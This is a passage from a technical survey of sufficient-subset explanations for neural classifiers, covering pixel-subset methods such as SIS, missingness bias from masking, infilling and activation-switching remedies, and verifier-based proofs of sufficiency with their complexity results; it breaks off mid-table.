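| full | selected 5% | 92.5 (70.7) | 94.8 (75.2) | 93.3 (74.0) |
| full | random 5% | 10.0 (10.0) | 10.1 (10.1) | 10.0 (10.0) |
| selected 5% | selected 5% | 92.5 (70.6) | 95.0 (75.3) | 92.6 (73.3) |
| random 5% | random 5% | 50.3 (44.0) | 51.3 (45.2) | 53.7 (46.9) |

The procedure largely guarantees the result in the second row. SIS selects pixels that preserve the network's own prediction, so the network will tend to repeat that prediction, whether right or wrong. On CIFAR-10-C, for example, ResNet18 is wrong about a quarter of the full corrupted pictures and about a quarter of the reduced ones. The procedure doesn't guarantee that 5% of the pixels will be enough, so that result is a finding about these networks. They were also slightly more confident on the reduced pictures than on the full ones, by 0.012 to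 0.035 on average.

The argument that something is wrong therefore depends on two other results. In the first, new networks trained only on the selected pixels of the training pictures reached 92.5–95.0% accuracy on the selected pixels of the test pictures, compared with 50–54% for random pixels. In the second, four people classified 100 pictures that the networks had classified correctly and with high confidence. They were right on 19.2% when 5% of the pixels were visible, 40.0% with 30%, and 68.2% with 50%, compared with about 94% for people on full pictures. So the selected pixels seem to mean little to a person, though the comparison is a bit unfair because the networks had learned from thousands of reduced pictures and the participants received no examples.

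Carter and colleagues conclude from the retraining that the selected pixels carry a real statistical signal in the dataset, noting that it worked even when one type of network selected the pixels and another learned from them. But the scores may have another explanation, because ResNet20 seems to have recovered ResNet18's answers, perhaps partly from which pixels were visible rather than from their colors. ResNet20 scored 94.9% when it learned from ResNet18's selections, compared with 92.5% on full pictures. On CIFAR-10-C it scored 75.1%, the same as ResNet18 itself, compared with 69.4% on full pictures. The random pixels are cleaner evidence, because their positions can't depend on the picture. They show that 5% of the pixels carry a lot of information about the label, but far less than the selected pixels suggest.

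A network trained on full pictures classifies poorly when it sees only the subsets another network selected. The second ResNet18 was 25.8% accurate on these subsets, a ResNet20 was 29.2% accurate, and a VGG16 was 27.5% accurate. The retrained networks classified only 21–42% of the full test pictures correctly.

### Do larger sets mean a better classifier?

People recognized more pictures when more pixels were visible, so Carter and colleagues treat larger sufficient sets as a sign of less overinterpretation. At every threshold, the sets were smaller for pictures that a network misclassified than for those it classified correctly. Confidence was lower on the misclassified pictures, which should make their sets larger, so it doesn't explain the difference.

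Ensembling, or averaging the outputs of several networks, was one of two changes to the classifiers that increased the size of the sets. The proposed explanation is that each network relies on different pixels, so the ensemble is confident only when the pixels used by several networks are present. Ensembling five ResNet18 networks also raised accuracy from 95.2% to 96.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.1% to 77.0% on CIFAR-10-C, compared with single networks.

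The other change was input dropout, which sets a random 20% of the pixels to zero during both training and testing. It lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.0–2.6 percentage points but raised it on CIFAR-10-C by 5.3–6.3 points, to 75.5% for ResNet20 and 80.4% for the other two models. Randomly missing pixels resemble some of the noise in CIFAR-10-C, which may account for part of the gain.

However, larger sets are only weak evidence that a network relies on better features. Temperature scaling makes a network less confident without changing which class it predicts. It increased the average set from 2.5% to 3.5% of the picture for ResNet18, and from 2.2% to 8.3% for VGG16, although only 23 pictures still reached 99% confidence with VGG16. An ensemble's sets could also be larger because the ensemble is less confident.

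### The same test on ImageNet

The Inception v3 network needed an average of 9.1% of an ImageNet image's pixels to reach 90% confidence. Some of the sets look like shortcuts. The set for a pizza was mostly the edge of the plate and the table, the set for a giant panda included bamboo, and the set for a traffic light consisted of sky. A vision transformer, a newer type of network, gave similar examples.

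Inception v3 scored 77.2% on full images, and a new copy trained on only the selected 10% of pixels scored 71.4%. But another copy trained on a random 10% scored 64.5%, and the correct class was among its top five guesses more often than for the copy trained on selected pixels (85.4% against 83.7%). A random 10% is still almost 9,000 pixels spread across the image, which may well be enough to make out the object. The study describes the selected subsets as indiscernible to people, but it tested people only on CIFAR-10.

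The sets clustered along the borders of the pictures, which Carter and colleagues took as a sign that the network relies heavily on backgrounds. The search method may be partly responsible. On CIFAR-10, the batched version also favored the edges, while the original version found different sets for the same pictures. With ResNet20, even the original version favored the bottom edge. When the team made it break ties at random, the sets moved toward the center. All of these sets are sufficient, so finding one at the border doesn't rule out another on the object.

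### Searching inside the network

Researchers still use minimal sufficient sets of pixels as explanations, for example in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026). Several other recent methods change what the search hides or how it proceeds.

*DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) hides a classifier's internal units instead of pixels. In a convolutional network, the units are feature maps, which are grids that record where a pattern occurs in the picture. In a vision transformer, they are the internal representations of 196 patches of the picture. To find a small set of units that preserves the predicted class, DD-CAM uses delta debugging, a programming technique for finding the part of an input that crashes a program.

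Suppose there are eight units and the prediction requires only units 2 and 4. Hiding units 1–4 changes the prediction, but hiding 5–8 does not, so the algorithm discards 5–8. Hiding either half of the remaining four changes the prediction, so it tries single units and discards unit 1. It then splits the remaining three, has to try single units again, and discards unit 3. Hiding either of the last two units changes the prediction, so it stops. Discarding whole groups saves time. With M units, the running time is of order M log M in good cases and M² in the worst case.

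For networks that add up the contributions of their units, *DD-CAM* tests each unit only once and claims the same guarantee, that no single unit can be dropped. That guarantee doesn't always hold. Suppose that units A, B and C contribute +2, +2 and −3 to the predicted class's lead over its only rival, for a total of +1. Hiding A makes the lead negative, so A stays, and B stays for the same reason. Hiding C keeps the lead positive, so C is dropped. This leaves {A, B}, although either unit would now be enough alone. A second pass would remove one of them.

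Khadka and colleagues turn the selected units into a heat map of the picture. They compared these maps with the boxes that radiologists had drawn around abnormalities in 1,000 chest X-rays. The overlap (the shared area divided by the total area covered by map and box) was 0.263, compared with 0.181 for the best of seven related methods. Still, only 31% of the highlighted area was inside the boxes. The heat map isn't a sufficient set of pixels, because each unit in the last layers contains information from a large part of the picture. In transformers, DD-CAM also always keeps one additional unit that has collected information from every patch.

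Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen (2026), in *OPTIMUS-Prime*, also search among internal units, which they call concepts, but require the prediction to hold for every possible value of the hidden ones. This is feasible because they use the last layer before the output, where the scores are weighted sums, and limit each unit's value to between 0 and 1. For a set S of visible units, the smallest possible lead over a rival class is

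Γ(S) = δ + Σ_{q in S} x_q Δ_q + Σ_{q not in S} min(0, Δ_q),

where x_q is the unit's value, Δ_q is the difference between its weights for the two classes, and δ is the difference between their constant terms. S is sufficient if Γ(S) is positive for every rival. Here a single pass really is enough, because hiding a unit can never increase Γ.

The guarantee makes the sets large. On a task with cats, dogs and birds, they contained an average of 354 or 372 of the 512 units, depending on the rule for choosing which unit to hide next. One reason may be that the guarantee covers combinations of values that no real picture produces. As with DD-CAM, the guarantee applies to the units and not to the pixels in the resulting heat map.

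### Learning the mask

SEAMS, a method by Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, returns to pixels but replaces the step-by-step search with optimization. Each pixel has a mask value between 0 (replaced) and 1 (kept), and intermediate values blend the two. The replacement is a mixture of a blurred copy and a heavily distorted copy of the same picture. The algorithm adjusts the mask to minimize

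average of ‖g(x̃) − g(x)‖² + λα,

where x is the picture, x̃ is the partly replaced picture after small random changes such as cropping, g is the output to preserve, and α controls how much of the picture the mask can keep. The output g can be the probability of a class, or the network's internal representation of the whole picture or its patches.

To test the masks, Trędowicz and colleagues kept the top 10% of the pixels and filled in the rest by interpolation. The average probability of the class was 74.2% for one vision transformer and 76.3% for another, compared with 56.4% and 58.9% for the best of the other methods. The fill was different from the one used in the optimization, so the procedure doesn't guarantee this success as directly as in the CIFAR-10 experiment. However, SEAMS has no threshold that each picture must reach, and the results varied widely between pictures. On 100 pictures,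 the average fell from 79.6% after 50 optimization steps to 73.1% after 500, because longer optimization gives smaller masks that no longer rank enough pixels to fill the 10% well.

The experiments also support the earlier finding that sufficient sets are specific to a network. When Trędowicz and colleagues repeated the optimization for the same network from different random starts, the masks correlated at 0.83–0.87. Masks for a vision transformer and a convolutional network correlated at only 0.27–0.33.

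### Requiring that the rest is not enough

In a picture with several strawberries, SEAMS often keeps just one or a few, since these are enough for the prediction. A small set can leave out other parts that would also have been enough. Jung, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Are Compact Rationales Free?*, address this in their work on microscope slides of tissue. The scans are so large that classifiers process them as hundreds or thousands of tiles. For a classifier that is already trained and stays fixed, they train a small additional network to choose tiles that meet two conditions:

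- sufficiency: with only the chosen tiles, the confidence in the correct class is at least τ;
- exclusion: with only the other tiles, it is at most β.

When the earlier classifier, which needs only a ruler or an ink mark, is given a photograph with both, the ruler alone meets the first condition but not the second. A set must also include the ink mark to meet both conditions. SIS handles this problem by continuing to search until the remaining features are no longer sufficient. In the tile method, the conditions are training goals, so an individual slide may not meet them.

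Jung and colleagues revealed the tiles in order of their score and counted how many a classifier needed to reach 90% confidence in the correct class. With the classifier TransMIL, the averages were 3.2 tiles for lung cancer, 3.9 for breast cancer and 10.6 for prostate cancer, excluding the 8–14% of slides that never reached 90%. TransMIL has no built-in ranking of tiles, so the new method was compared with a substitute ranking taken from TransMIL, and it needed 32–56% fewer tiles. With another classifier, ABMIL, the built-in ranking needed about 1.1 tiles for breast cancer, and the new method needed nearly three times as many.

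Random tiles did about as well as selected ones. For lung cancer, TransMIL had an AUC of 0.974 with all tiles, 0.954 with 32 selected tiles and 0.969 with 32 random ones. For breast and prostate cancer, the selected tiles did better than random ones by only 0.004 and 0.014. If almost any 32 tiles are enough, the sufficiency of a particular 32 is weak evidence of which tissue the classifier relies on. Jung and colleagues claim only that the tiles are sufficient for the model's output, not that a pathologist could make the diagnosis from them.

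## What should replace the features that are hidden?

Most classifiers need a full input, so every test of sufficiency has to fill in the hidden features, and how it does so can determine the result. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) compares 26 explanation methods and lists 14 ways they remove features, from setting them to zero to training a separate model for every subset of features.

It also requires, at a minimum, that the result not depend on the hidden values. Blurring, a common choice for images, doesn't meet this requirement. Jain, Salman and colleagues found in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) that a person can still roughly tell what a completely blurred photograph shows. If a classifier can too, even the empty set of features may look sufficient.

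### Baseline, probabilistic and robust sufficiency

*Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) sorts the existing tests into three forms. Here f(x) is the predicted class, and S is again the set of features that stay visible.

- Baseline: f(x_S, r) = f(x) for one fixed completion r.
- Probabilistic: P[f(x_S, Z) = f(x)] ≥ 1 − δ, where Z is a random completion from a stated distribution, normally that of the hidden features given x_S, and δ is the highest failure probability allowed.
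- Robust: f(x_S, z) = f(x) for every completion z in a stated region, such as all inputs within a distance ε of x.

Testing the baseline form, as the SIS procedure does, takes one run of the classifier per candidate set. For the probabilistic form, a tester can draw completions at random. If 59 independent draws all leave the prediction unchanged, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure probability is below 5%, since 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.049. The robust form requires a proof when the region is continuous, because no number of random draws can establish it.

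Suppose a classifier outputs x₁ AND x₂, which is 1 only if both features are 1. The input is (1, 1), and x₂ is hidden.

| Form | What replaces x₂ | Does the output stay 1? | Is {x₁} sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | yes | yes |
| Baseline | 0 | no | no |
| Probabilistic, δ = 0.05 | a draw from data where x₂ = 1 in 98% of cases with x₁ = 1 | 98% of the time | yes |
| Probabilistic, δ = 0.05 | a fair coin | 50% of the time | no |
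| Robust | either value | not if x₂ = 0 | no |

The classifier and the input are the same in every row. In the first row, the set passes only because the completion recreates the original input. If 1 is the baseline for both features, the empty set passes too. A similar problem occurs with real pictures. LIME, a widely used explanation method, hides random combinations of image regions and fits a linear model to the classifier's responses. *Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026) reports that LIME performs poorly when the replacement color resembles the region it covers. For a photograph of a band-aid, the paper tested eight rules for choosing the color, and none led LIME to rank the band-aid as the most important region.

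In the third row, {x₁} passes because x₂ is rarely 0 in the data when x₁ is 1, even though the prediction depends on x₂ as much as on x₁. The result also depends on drawing x₂ from the cases with x₁ = 1. Suppose x₁ is 1 in half of the data, and x₂ is 1 in only 10% of the other half. Then x₂ is 1 in 54% of all cases, so {x₁} fails if the tester draws x₂ from the whole dataset. According to *Explaining by Removing*, the standard software for SHAP, another popular method, draws from the whole dataset by default. The distribution of the hidden features given the visible ones is much harder to estimate.

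The robust form depends on its region in the same way. If both features can only be 0 or 1 and the region covers distances below 1, the region contains only the original input, so every set is sufficient. With a larger region, the robust form is the strictest of the three, because a set that passes it also passes with any baseline in the region and any distribution over it.

### Inputs unlike the training data

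A classifier has usually learned nothing about pictures full of black squares, so its response to them can be arbitrary. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives the example of the language model BERT being trained to classify single words as positive or negative. A tester replaces a word with BERT's marker for a missing word. This marker never occurs in the sentiment data, so the model's response to it depends largely on factors such as the training settings and what BERT had learned before this training.

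Hase and colleagues object that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from the data, but the explanation this test gives partly reflects accidents of training. They don't claim that the test gives a false answer about the model, and replacing the word did change the output. A baseline certificate can likewise be true and still be poor evidence of what the model learned to rely on.

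Jain and colleagues measured the size of this effect for images. They call it missingness bias, meaning errors caused by how a test removes features rather than by the loss of information. They cut ImageNet pictures into 196 patches each and removed more and more of the patches. For ResNet-50, a convolutional network, they painted the patches black. For ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, they dropped the patches from the computation.

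As the black area grew, ResNet-50 increasingly predicted a few unrelated classes, such as crossword puzzle, maze and carton. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were blacked out first. With a quarter of the image hidden, its new predictions were largely unrelated to the original class. ViT-S mostly kept its prediction or switched to a related class, for example from flatworm to sea slug.

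This comparison changes both the network and the method of removal. Jain and colleagues also tested ViT-S with the patches painted black. ViT-S showed much less bias than ResNet-50, but more than when they dropped the patches, so both the network and the removal method matter. Painting the patches other colors gave similar results for ResNet-50.

The pattern of the mask seems to be part of the problem, because scattered black squares look like a crossword. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2022) found that hiding random patches hurt ResNet-50's predictions more than hiding the most relevant patches first. The most relevant patches tend to be next to each other, so hiding them doesn't produce a grid.

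Missingness bias can make a sufficiency test too strict or too lenient. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a network correctly classifies as "tumor". Covering irrelevant parts of the scan with black patches changes the prediction to "healthy", even though the tumor is still visible. The visible tumor therefore fails the test, perhaps only because of the patches. For a scan of a healthy brain, the same bias would make the test too lenient, since almost any small set of features would keep the prediction at "healthy".

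They measure the bias by comparing how often the network predicts each class c on masked and on full inputs:

bias = Σ_c p_masked(c) · log[p_masked(c) / p_full(c)].

If the network classifies half of the full scans as healthy but 90% of the masked ones, the bias is 0.37 (with natural logarithms). The formula uses only the totals, so it can miss errors that cancel out. If masking changed equally many predictions in each direction, the bias would be zero.

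The bias also makes explanations depend on the color of the mask. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight mask colors and compared the regions it ranked highest. For ResNet-50, the top-ranked regions for different colors were little more similar than randomly chosen regions would be.

The available remedies differ in what they require and in which model they test.

| Remedy | Model that the test covers | Requirement |
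|---|---|---|
| Fill in realistic content | the original | a generative model, run for every completion |
| Train with random masks | the original, if its developers trained it this way | a decision before training |
| Retrain a copy on masked data | the copy | another training run |
| Correct the outputs | the original plus the correction | outputs for pairs of full and masked inputs |
| Switch off internal activations | the original weights, with a modified computation | access to the network's internals |

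### Filling in realistic content

Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, proposed replacing hidden pixels with content that could plausibly have been there. The classifier's response to the visible part is then an average over such content:

P(c | x_S) = E[P(c | x_S, Z)], with Z drawn from p(Z | x_S).

One method uses a generative model in place of the unknown distribution p. It searches for a small region of the picture that keeps the score of class c high when the model fills in the rest, which takes about a minute per picture on one graphics processor. With the strongest generative model tested, less of the selected region lay outside the box around the object than when average colors, blur or noise replaced the hidden pixels. This is weak evidence for questions about shortcuts, because if a network relies on the background,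 the selected region should lie outside the box.

The choice of generative model matters a lot. Lindl and colleagues measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares a network's internal responses to altered and real pictures. Lower values mean more realistic pictures. The distance was 6.7 with the fairly recent infilling model LaMa, 30.5 with flat average colors, and 56.5 with the older model DeepFill, so by this measure DeepFill's pictures were less realistic than those filled with flat colors. One explanation took about 12 seconds with LaMa and 4 seconds with flat colors.

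Infilling can also restore what the mask was meant to hide. In a photograph of rose hips, LaMa rebuilt the fruit from traces at the edge of the mask, and extending the mask by eight pixels solved this. But a generative model may restore a hidden object even without such traces. Balasubramanian and Feizi give the example of a dog's snout, which the model may redraw because the rest of the dog is visible. Under the probabilistic definition this isn't a mistake, since nearly all dogs have snouts. The same thing happens in the 98% case of the AND example, where a set passes although the classifier also needs the hidden feature.

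Filling in the hidden features with a model of the data can hide a shortcut. The earlier classifier outputs "malignant" whenever there is a ruler, and 77% of suspicious-looking lesions in the data have one (38.5 of every 50). If a suspicious lesion stays visible and a model of these data fills in the rest, it adds a ruler 77% of the time. The prediction therefore stays at "malignant" in 77% of completions, compared with 50% if the presence of a ruler were a coin toss. The lesion would pass at δ = 0.25, although the classifier never uses it. The stronger the link between shortcut and lesion in the data, the more sufficient the lesion looks.

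Image generators are also less reliable when they fill large holes. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses a generator to turn the most relevant part of a picture into the classifier's second-choice class. It fills in at most 50% of the picture, because the generator often adds another object when the hole is larger. Testing whether 5% of the pixels are sufficient would require filling in the other 95%.

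### Training on masked inputs

Another remedy is to include masked inputs in the classifier's training data. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of every training example, keeping a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its words. Bassan and colleagues object that random masks can hide critical features and hurt performance, but the measured drop in accuracy was small, averaging 0.7 percentage points across six datasets. Accuracy on masked inputs improved by up to 22.9 points.

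Training on masked copies also changed the results of sufficiency tests. Hase and colleagues measured how much confidence in the predicted class a model loses when only the selected words remain. On SNLI, a dataset of premises and hypotheses, a random search found sets of words with which an ordinary model was 1.5 points more confident than with the full text. For models trained on masked copies, the best sets it found lost 15.4 points. They attribute this to unfamiliar inputs, on which it is easier to find a subset that pushes the confidence to an extreme. Part of the apparent sufficiency on SNLI was therefore an artifact of unfamiliar inputs, though scores on the other datasets changed little. The same effect may have contributed to the confident predictions in *Overinterpretation*, which kept 5% of the pixels and set the rest to zero.

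Hase and colleagues also compared five ways of removing words from ordinary models. The two best were replacing the word with BERT's marker for a missing word and making the model ignore the word's position. Averaging over words proposed by a language model, the closest equivalent of infilling, was often more than 10 points worse than the best method. The comparison measured how often the model still predicted the original label, and a fluent replacement can change a sentence's meaning, so this result doesn't show that the proposed words were unfamiliar to the model.

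If developers train a classifier with masks before putting it into use, the model they test is the one in use. But retraining an existing classifier produces a different model. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half of the patches painted black, which took about 20 hours on four graphics processors. The new network kept its predictions much longer as patches were removed, which is the purpose of retraining, but this means a set of patches can be sufficient for the new network and not for the old one. For ViT-S, the original and retrained versions behaved almost identically, so Jain and colleagues considered retraining unnecessary.

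A retrained model's estimate depends on its training target. If it is trained on the true labels, it approximates P(Y | X_S), which concerns sufficiency for the label. If it is trained on the original model's outputs, it approximates E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], the original's average output given the visible features. In the AND example, such a model would output 0.98 for x₁ = 1, which is the correct average but doesn't show that the original always outputs 0 when x₂ = 0. If the masks depend on the input, a retrained model may also learn to infer the label from the masks' shape.

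Sridhar and colleagues' method, MCal, leaves the classifier unchanged and applies a linear correction, Wz + b, to its vector of class scores z. This adds only m² + m parameters for m classes. They fit the correction so that the output for a masked input matches the classifier's original prediction for the full input. MCal reduced missingness bias on medical images, texts and tables, often by more than retraining did. However, a sufficiency test measures almost the same agreement that the correction is fitted to produce, so any improvement in sufficiency scores is partly a result of the fitting itself.

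### Switching off activations instead of pixels

Convolutional networks can't drop patches as transformers do, but a tester can apply the mask inside the network. Balasubramanian and Feizi's method, layer masking, carries the mask through every layer and, at each one, extends the visible area slightly with averages of neighboring values to avoid sharp edges. With this method, ResNet-50 stayed above 70% accuracy on ImageNet with up to half of the patches removed at random.

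Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Activation-Deactivation*, switch off the internal activations that correspond to hidden pixels. Their algorithm for convolutional networks, ConvAD, works as follows:

1. Run a layer of the network as usual.
2. For each position in its output, compute the share of inputs that came from visible positions.
3. Set the activations at that position to zero if the share is not above a threshold τ, and mark the position as hidden for the next layer.
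4. Repeat for the following layers.

This requires no training, and when nothing is hidden, the network computes exactly what it did before, which layer masking doesn't guarantee. In the experiments, τ was 0, so a position was switched off only if all its inputs were hidden.

Chanchal and colleagues searched for minimal sufficient sets of pixels with three convolutional networks, using 150 pictures from each of three datasets. In one picture of an ibex, the sets found with four different pixel replacements all kept the prediction "ibex" without including any part of the animal, while the set found with ConvAD included part of it. They also pasted each set onto 100 new backgrounds and counted how often the prediction stayed the same. They report that ConvAD was 30–40% better on average than the other methods, and that its sets transferred better to other networks, by up to 22%.

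These are relative gains. With other photographs as backgrounds, even the ConvAD sets that preserved at least 90% of the original confidence kept their class only about 20% of the time, a failure probability of about 80% under the probabilistic definition. This is a harsh test, because the other photographs contain objects that can also influence the prediction. But it shows that a set can be sufficient when the other features are switched off and still be insufficient in most real pictures.

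ConvAD also doesn't hide pixels completely, because a convolution at the edge of the mask combines visible and hidden values. The problem is worst for scattered pixels, where a large share of the convolutions cover both kinds.

Switching off activations still involves choosing a baseline, since zero is also a value, but one set inside the network. Even a model's built-in way of handling missing features can introduce bias. On two medical datasets, Sridhar and colleagues found that XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, showed more missingness bias when it used its own rule for missing values than when they filled in averages.

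## Can sufficiency be proved for a neural network?

The robust form of sufficiency requires the prediction to hold for every completion in a region. If the region is continuous, a proof has to cover infinitely many completions. Programs called neural network verifiers can produce such proofs, though so far only for fairly small networks.

A verifier needs a network, a set of allowed inputs and an unwanted kind of output. It either finds an allowed input that leads to the unwanted output or proves that there is none. The query for checking whether a set S is sufficient for the model at an input x has three parts:

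- Each feature in S keeps its value from x.
- Every other feature can take any value in a stated range, such as all possible values, or all values within a distance ε of its value in x.
- The unwanted output is any output in which another class scores higher than the class predicted for x.

If the verifier finds such an input, S is not sufficient, and the input is a counterexample, meaning a completion that changes the prediction. If the verifier proves that no such input exists, S is sufficient, and the query and proof together form a sufficiency certificate. The prediction may still be incorrect, since the certificate only covers the model's behavior.

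Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass on a positive one unchanged. For any choice of which units output zero, the network is a linear function, and standard methods can determine exactly whether the unwanted output is possible. But N units have up to 2^N such choices, so verifiers try to rule out most of them without examining each one.

Another method, which takes less computation, is to calculate bounds on the network's outputs. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* with three features, the input (0, 1, 1) and a network that predicts class 2. Suppose the second and third features stay at 1 and the first can take any value from 0 to 1. A hidden unit that computes 2x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ then has a value between 3 and 5. Repeating this for the other units gives a score between 15 and 22 for class 1 and between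 46 and 55 for class 2. Class 2 always scores higher, so the second and third features are sufficient for the prediction.

Such bounds are valid but can be too wide. Suppose a score is 0.5 + a − b, where the units a and b both equal the same free feature, which ranges from 0 to 1. The score is always 0.5, but bounding a and b separately gives a range from −0.5 to 1.5. A verifier that relies only on bounds may therefore fail to certify a sufficient set.

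### From logic to network verifiers

The idea comes from logic, where an implicant of a true-or-false formula is a choice of values for some of its variables that makes the formula true whatever values the other variables take. It is a prime implicant if no variable can be dropped from it. The formula "ruler or ink mark" has two prime implicants, one for each cue.

An abductive explanation of a classifier's prediction is, in the terms used here, a minimal sufficient set in the robust form. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) cites Shih and colleagues (2018) for prime implicants and Ignatiev and colleagues (2019) for abductive explanations. According to *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026), Ignatiev and colleagues described a neural network by linear constraints and let each feature outside the set take any value between its lowest and highest. Later methods,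 such as VeriX (2023), usually allow only values close to the original input, which lets them use existing verifiers built to test whether small changes to an input can change a network's prediction.

### Dropping one feature at a time

The usual way to find a minimal set is a greedy algorithm:

1. Start with all features in S.
2. Pick a feature and ask the verifier whether S would still be sufficient without it.
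3. If so, drop the feature. If not, keep it.
4. Repeat until every feature has had its turn.

This takes one query per feature, and a single pass is enough to find a minimal set. When the algorithm keeps a feature, a counterexample exists in which that feature is free. Dropping more features later only adds completions, so the counterexample remains. With a single fixed completion, a second pass may be needed, as in the DD-CAM example. If the verifier runs out of time on a query, the algorithm has to keep the feature, so the final set is still sufficient but may not be minimal.

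Suppose a classifier computes the score x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1.5 and outputs "malignant" if the score is positive. Each feature ranges from 0 to 1, and the input is (1, 1, 1), which has a score of 1.5.

| Feature to drop | Features still fixed | Lowest possible score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | x₂, x₃ | 0.5 | drop x₁ |
| x₂ | x₃ | −0.5 | keep x₂ |
| x₃ | x₂ | −0.5 | keep x₃ |

The algorithm returns {x₂, x₃}. If it had started with x₃, it would have returned {x₁, x₂}. Any two features are sufficient and no single one is, so the order alone decides which pair it returns.

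The order also generally affects the size of the set. In an experiment on MNIST, whose images of handwritten digits have 784 pixels each, *Explaining, Fast and Slow* reports that the sets averaged 153 pixels when the algorithm first tried to drop the pixels to which the output was least sensitive, and 231 when it went through the pixels in their original order.

### A small region can make the certificate trivial

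Suppose each feature of the same input can change by at most 0.2. Even if all three features fall to 0.8, the score is 0.9, so the prediction can't change and the empty set is "sufficient". The table shows how the answer depends on the allowed change.

| Allowed change | Lowest score, one feature free | Lowest score, two free | Lowest score, three free | Smallest sufficient set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
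| 0.2 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.9 | empty |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.3 | any one feature |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | any two features |

The certificate for the empty set is correct, but it shows only that small changes to the features don't affect the prediction, not that the prediction is independent of them.

This can hide a shortcut. Suppose a feature R is 1 when a ruler is fully visible and 0 when there is none, and a classifier outputs "malignant" whenever R is above 0.5. If a photograph shows the whole ruler and R may change by at most 0.2, R stays at 0.8 or higher. Every permitted completion therefore still contains the ruler and is classified as malignant, so the lesion is judged sufficient even though the classifier never uses it.

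The regions in published experiments are often small. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* uses a radius ε of 0.01 for two image datasets and 0.001 for a third. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.01 is about 2.5 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary picture, far too little to remove a ruler. The radius also greatly affects the size of the sets. On MNIST, the average set grew from 59 pixels at a radius of 0.007 to 219 pixels at 0.012.

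Nearly trivial certificates also occur with tabular data. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) used a radius of 0.1 on nine datasets. On the Breast Cancer dataset, which has 30 features, the smallest sufficient sets for one type of model contained 1.6% of the features on average. This is about half a feature per prediction, so more than half of the sets must have been empty. Boumazouza and colleagues avoid this problem by averaging only over inputs whose prediction can change within the region.

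A larger region gives a stronger guarantee, but the sets grow and the queries usually become harder.

### How hard is it to find the smallest set?

A minimal set can be much larger than the smallest sufficient set. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, the source of the three forms of sufficiency, Bassan and colleagues also prove how hard it is to find the smallest sufficient set for networks with ReLU units. They study the problem in its standard yes-or-no form, asking whether a sufficient set with at most k features exists.

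| Form | Checking one given set | Does a sufficient set with at most k features exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | one run of the network | NP-complete |
| Probabilistic | exact checking is a counting problem | NP^PP-hard |
| Robust | finding a counterexample is NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

NP contains the problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. The NP-complete problems are the hardest of these, and nobody knows a method that solves them efficiently in every case. The robust question is probably harder still, because even a proposed set is difficult to check. Its form is "is there a set such that, for all completions, the prediction stays unchanged?", and problems that combine "there is" and "for all" in this way belong to the class Σ₂ᵖ. Barceló and colleagues proved the result in 2020 for features that are either 0 or 1, and Bassan and colleagues later extended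 it to continuous features.

In the probabilistic form, the condition must hold for at least a share 1 − δ of completions rather than all of them. Deciding exactly whether a set reaches that share involves counting completions, which PP represents in the table. The proof builds on a 2021 result by Wäldchen and colleagues and uses binary inputs that are all equally likely. It shows that the problem is at least as hard as any in NP^PP, but not that it belongs to that class.

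Accepting a somewhat larger set doesn't make the problem much easier. With n features, finding a set within a factor of n^(1/2 − c) of the smallest size is still Σ₂ᵖ-hard for the robust form, for any constant c above zero. Roughly speaking, no efficient method can guarantee a set less than 100 times the smallest size for an image with 10,000 pixels, since the square root of 10,000 is 100. For the probabilistic form, coming within a factor of n^(1 − c) is NP-hard.

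Under standard assumptions, the number of verifier calls needed to find the smallest robust set grows faster in the worst case than any polynomial in the problem's size, however fast the verifier is. Finding a minimal set instead takes only one call per feature, but each call still solves an NP-hard problem that tends to get harder as the network grows. The probabilistic form is easier to check if statistical evidence is enough, because a few dozen random completions can test a given set, whatever the size of the network.

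These results all concern the worst case, so proving sufficiency may be much easier for a particular trained network. Recent methods exploit this by making the queries easier, using fewer of them, or restricting the network's design.

### Checking a smaller network first

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* makes the queries easier with a technique called abstraction and refinement. It merges hidden units that behave similarly and adds an interval that covers the resulting error. The smaller, abstract network therefore outputs a range for each class, and the original network's score is always inside that range. If the predicted class wins throughout the ranges, a set is sufficient for the original network too. For each feature, the algorithm works as follows:

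1. Ask the verifier whether the set is sufficient without this feature for a network with 10% of the original units.
2. If so, drop the feature.
3. If not, run the counterexample through the original network. If it changes the prediction there as well, keep the feature.
4. Otherwise the merging caused the failure, so split some merged units and try again with a larger network.

Given enough time, this returns the same set as the greedy algorithm. The table compares the two on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. The numbers of weights are calculated from the layer sizes in the paper, and the last column gives the average number of pixels in the set after time limits of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 seconds respectively.

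| Dataset | Pixels | Weights | Radius | Time per picture, greedy → new | Set at the time limit, greedy → new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.4 million | 0.01 | 208 s → 122 s | 409 → 204 |
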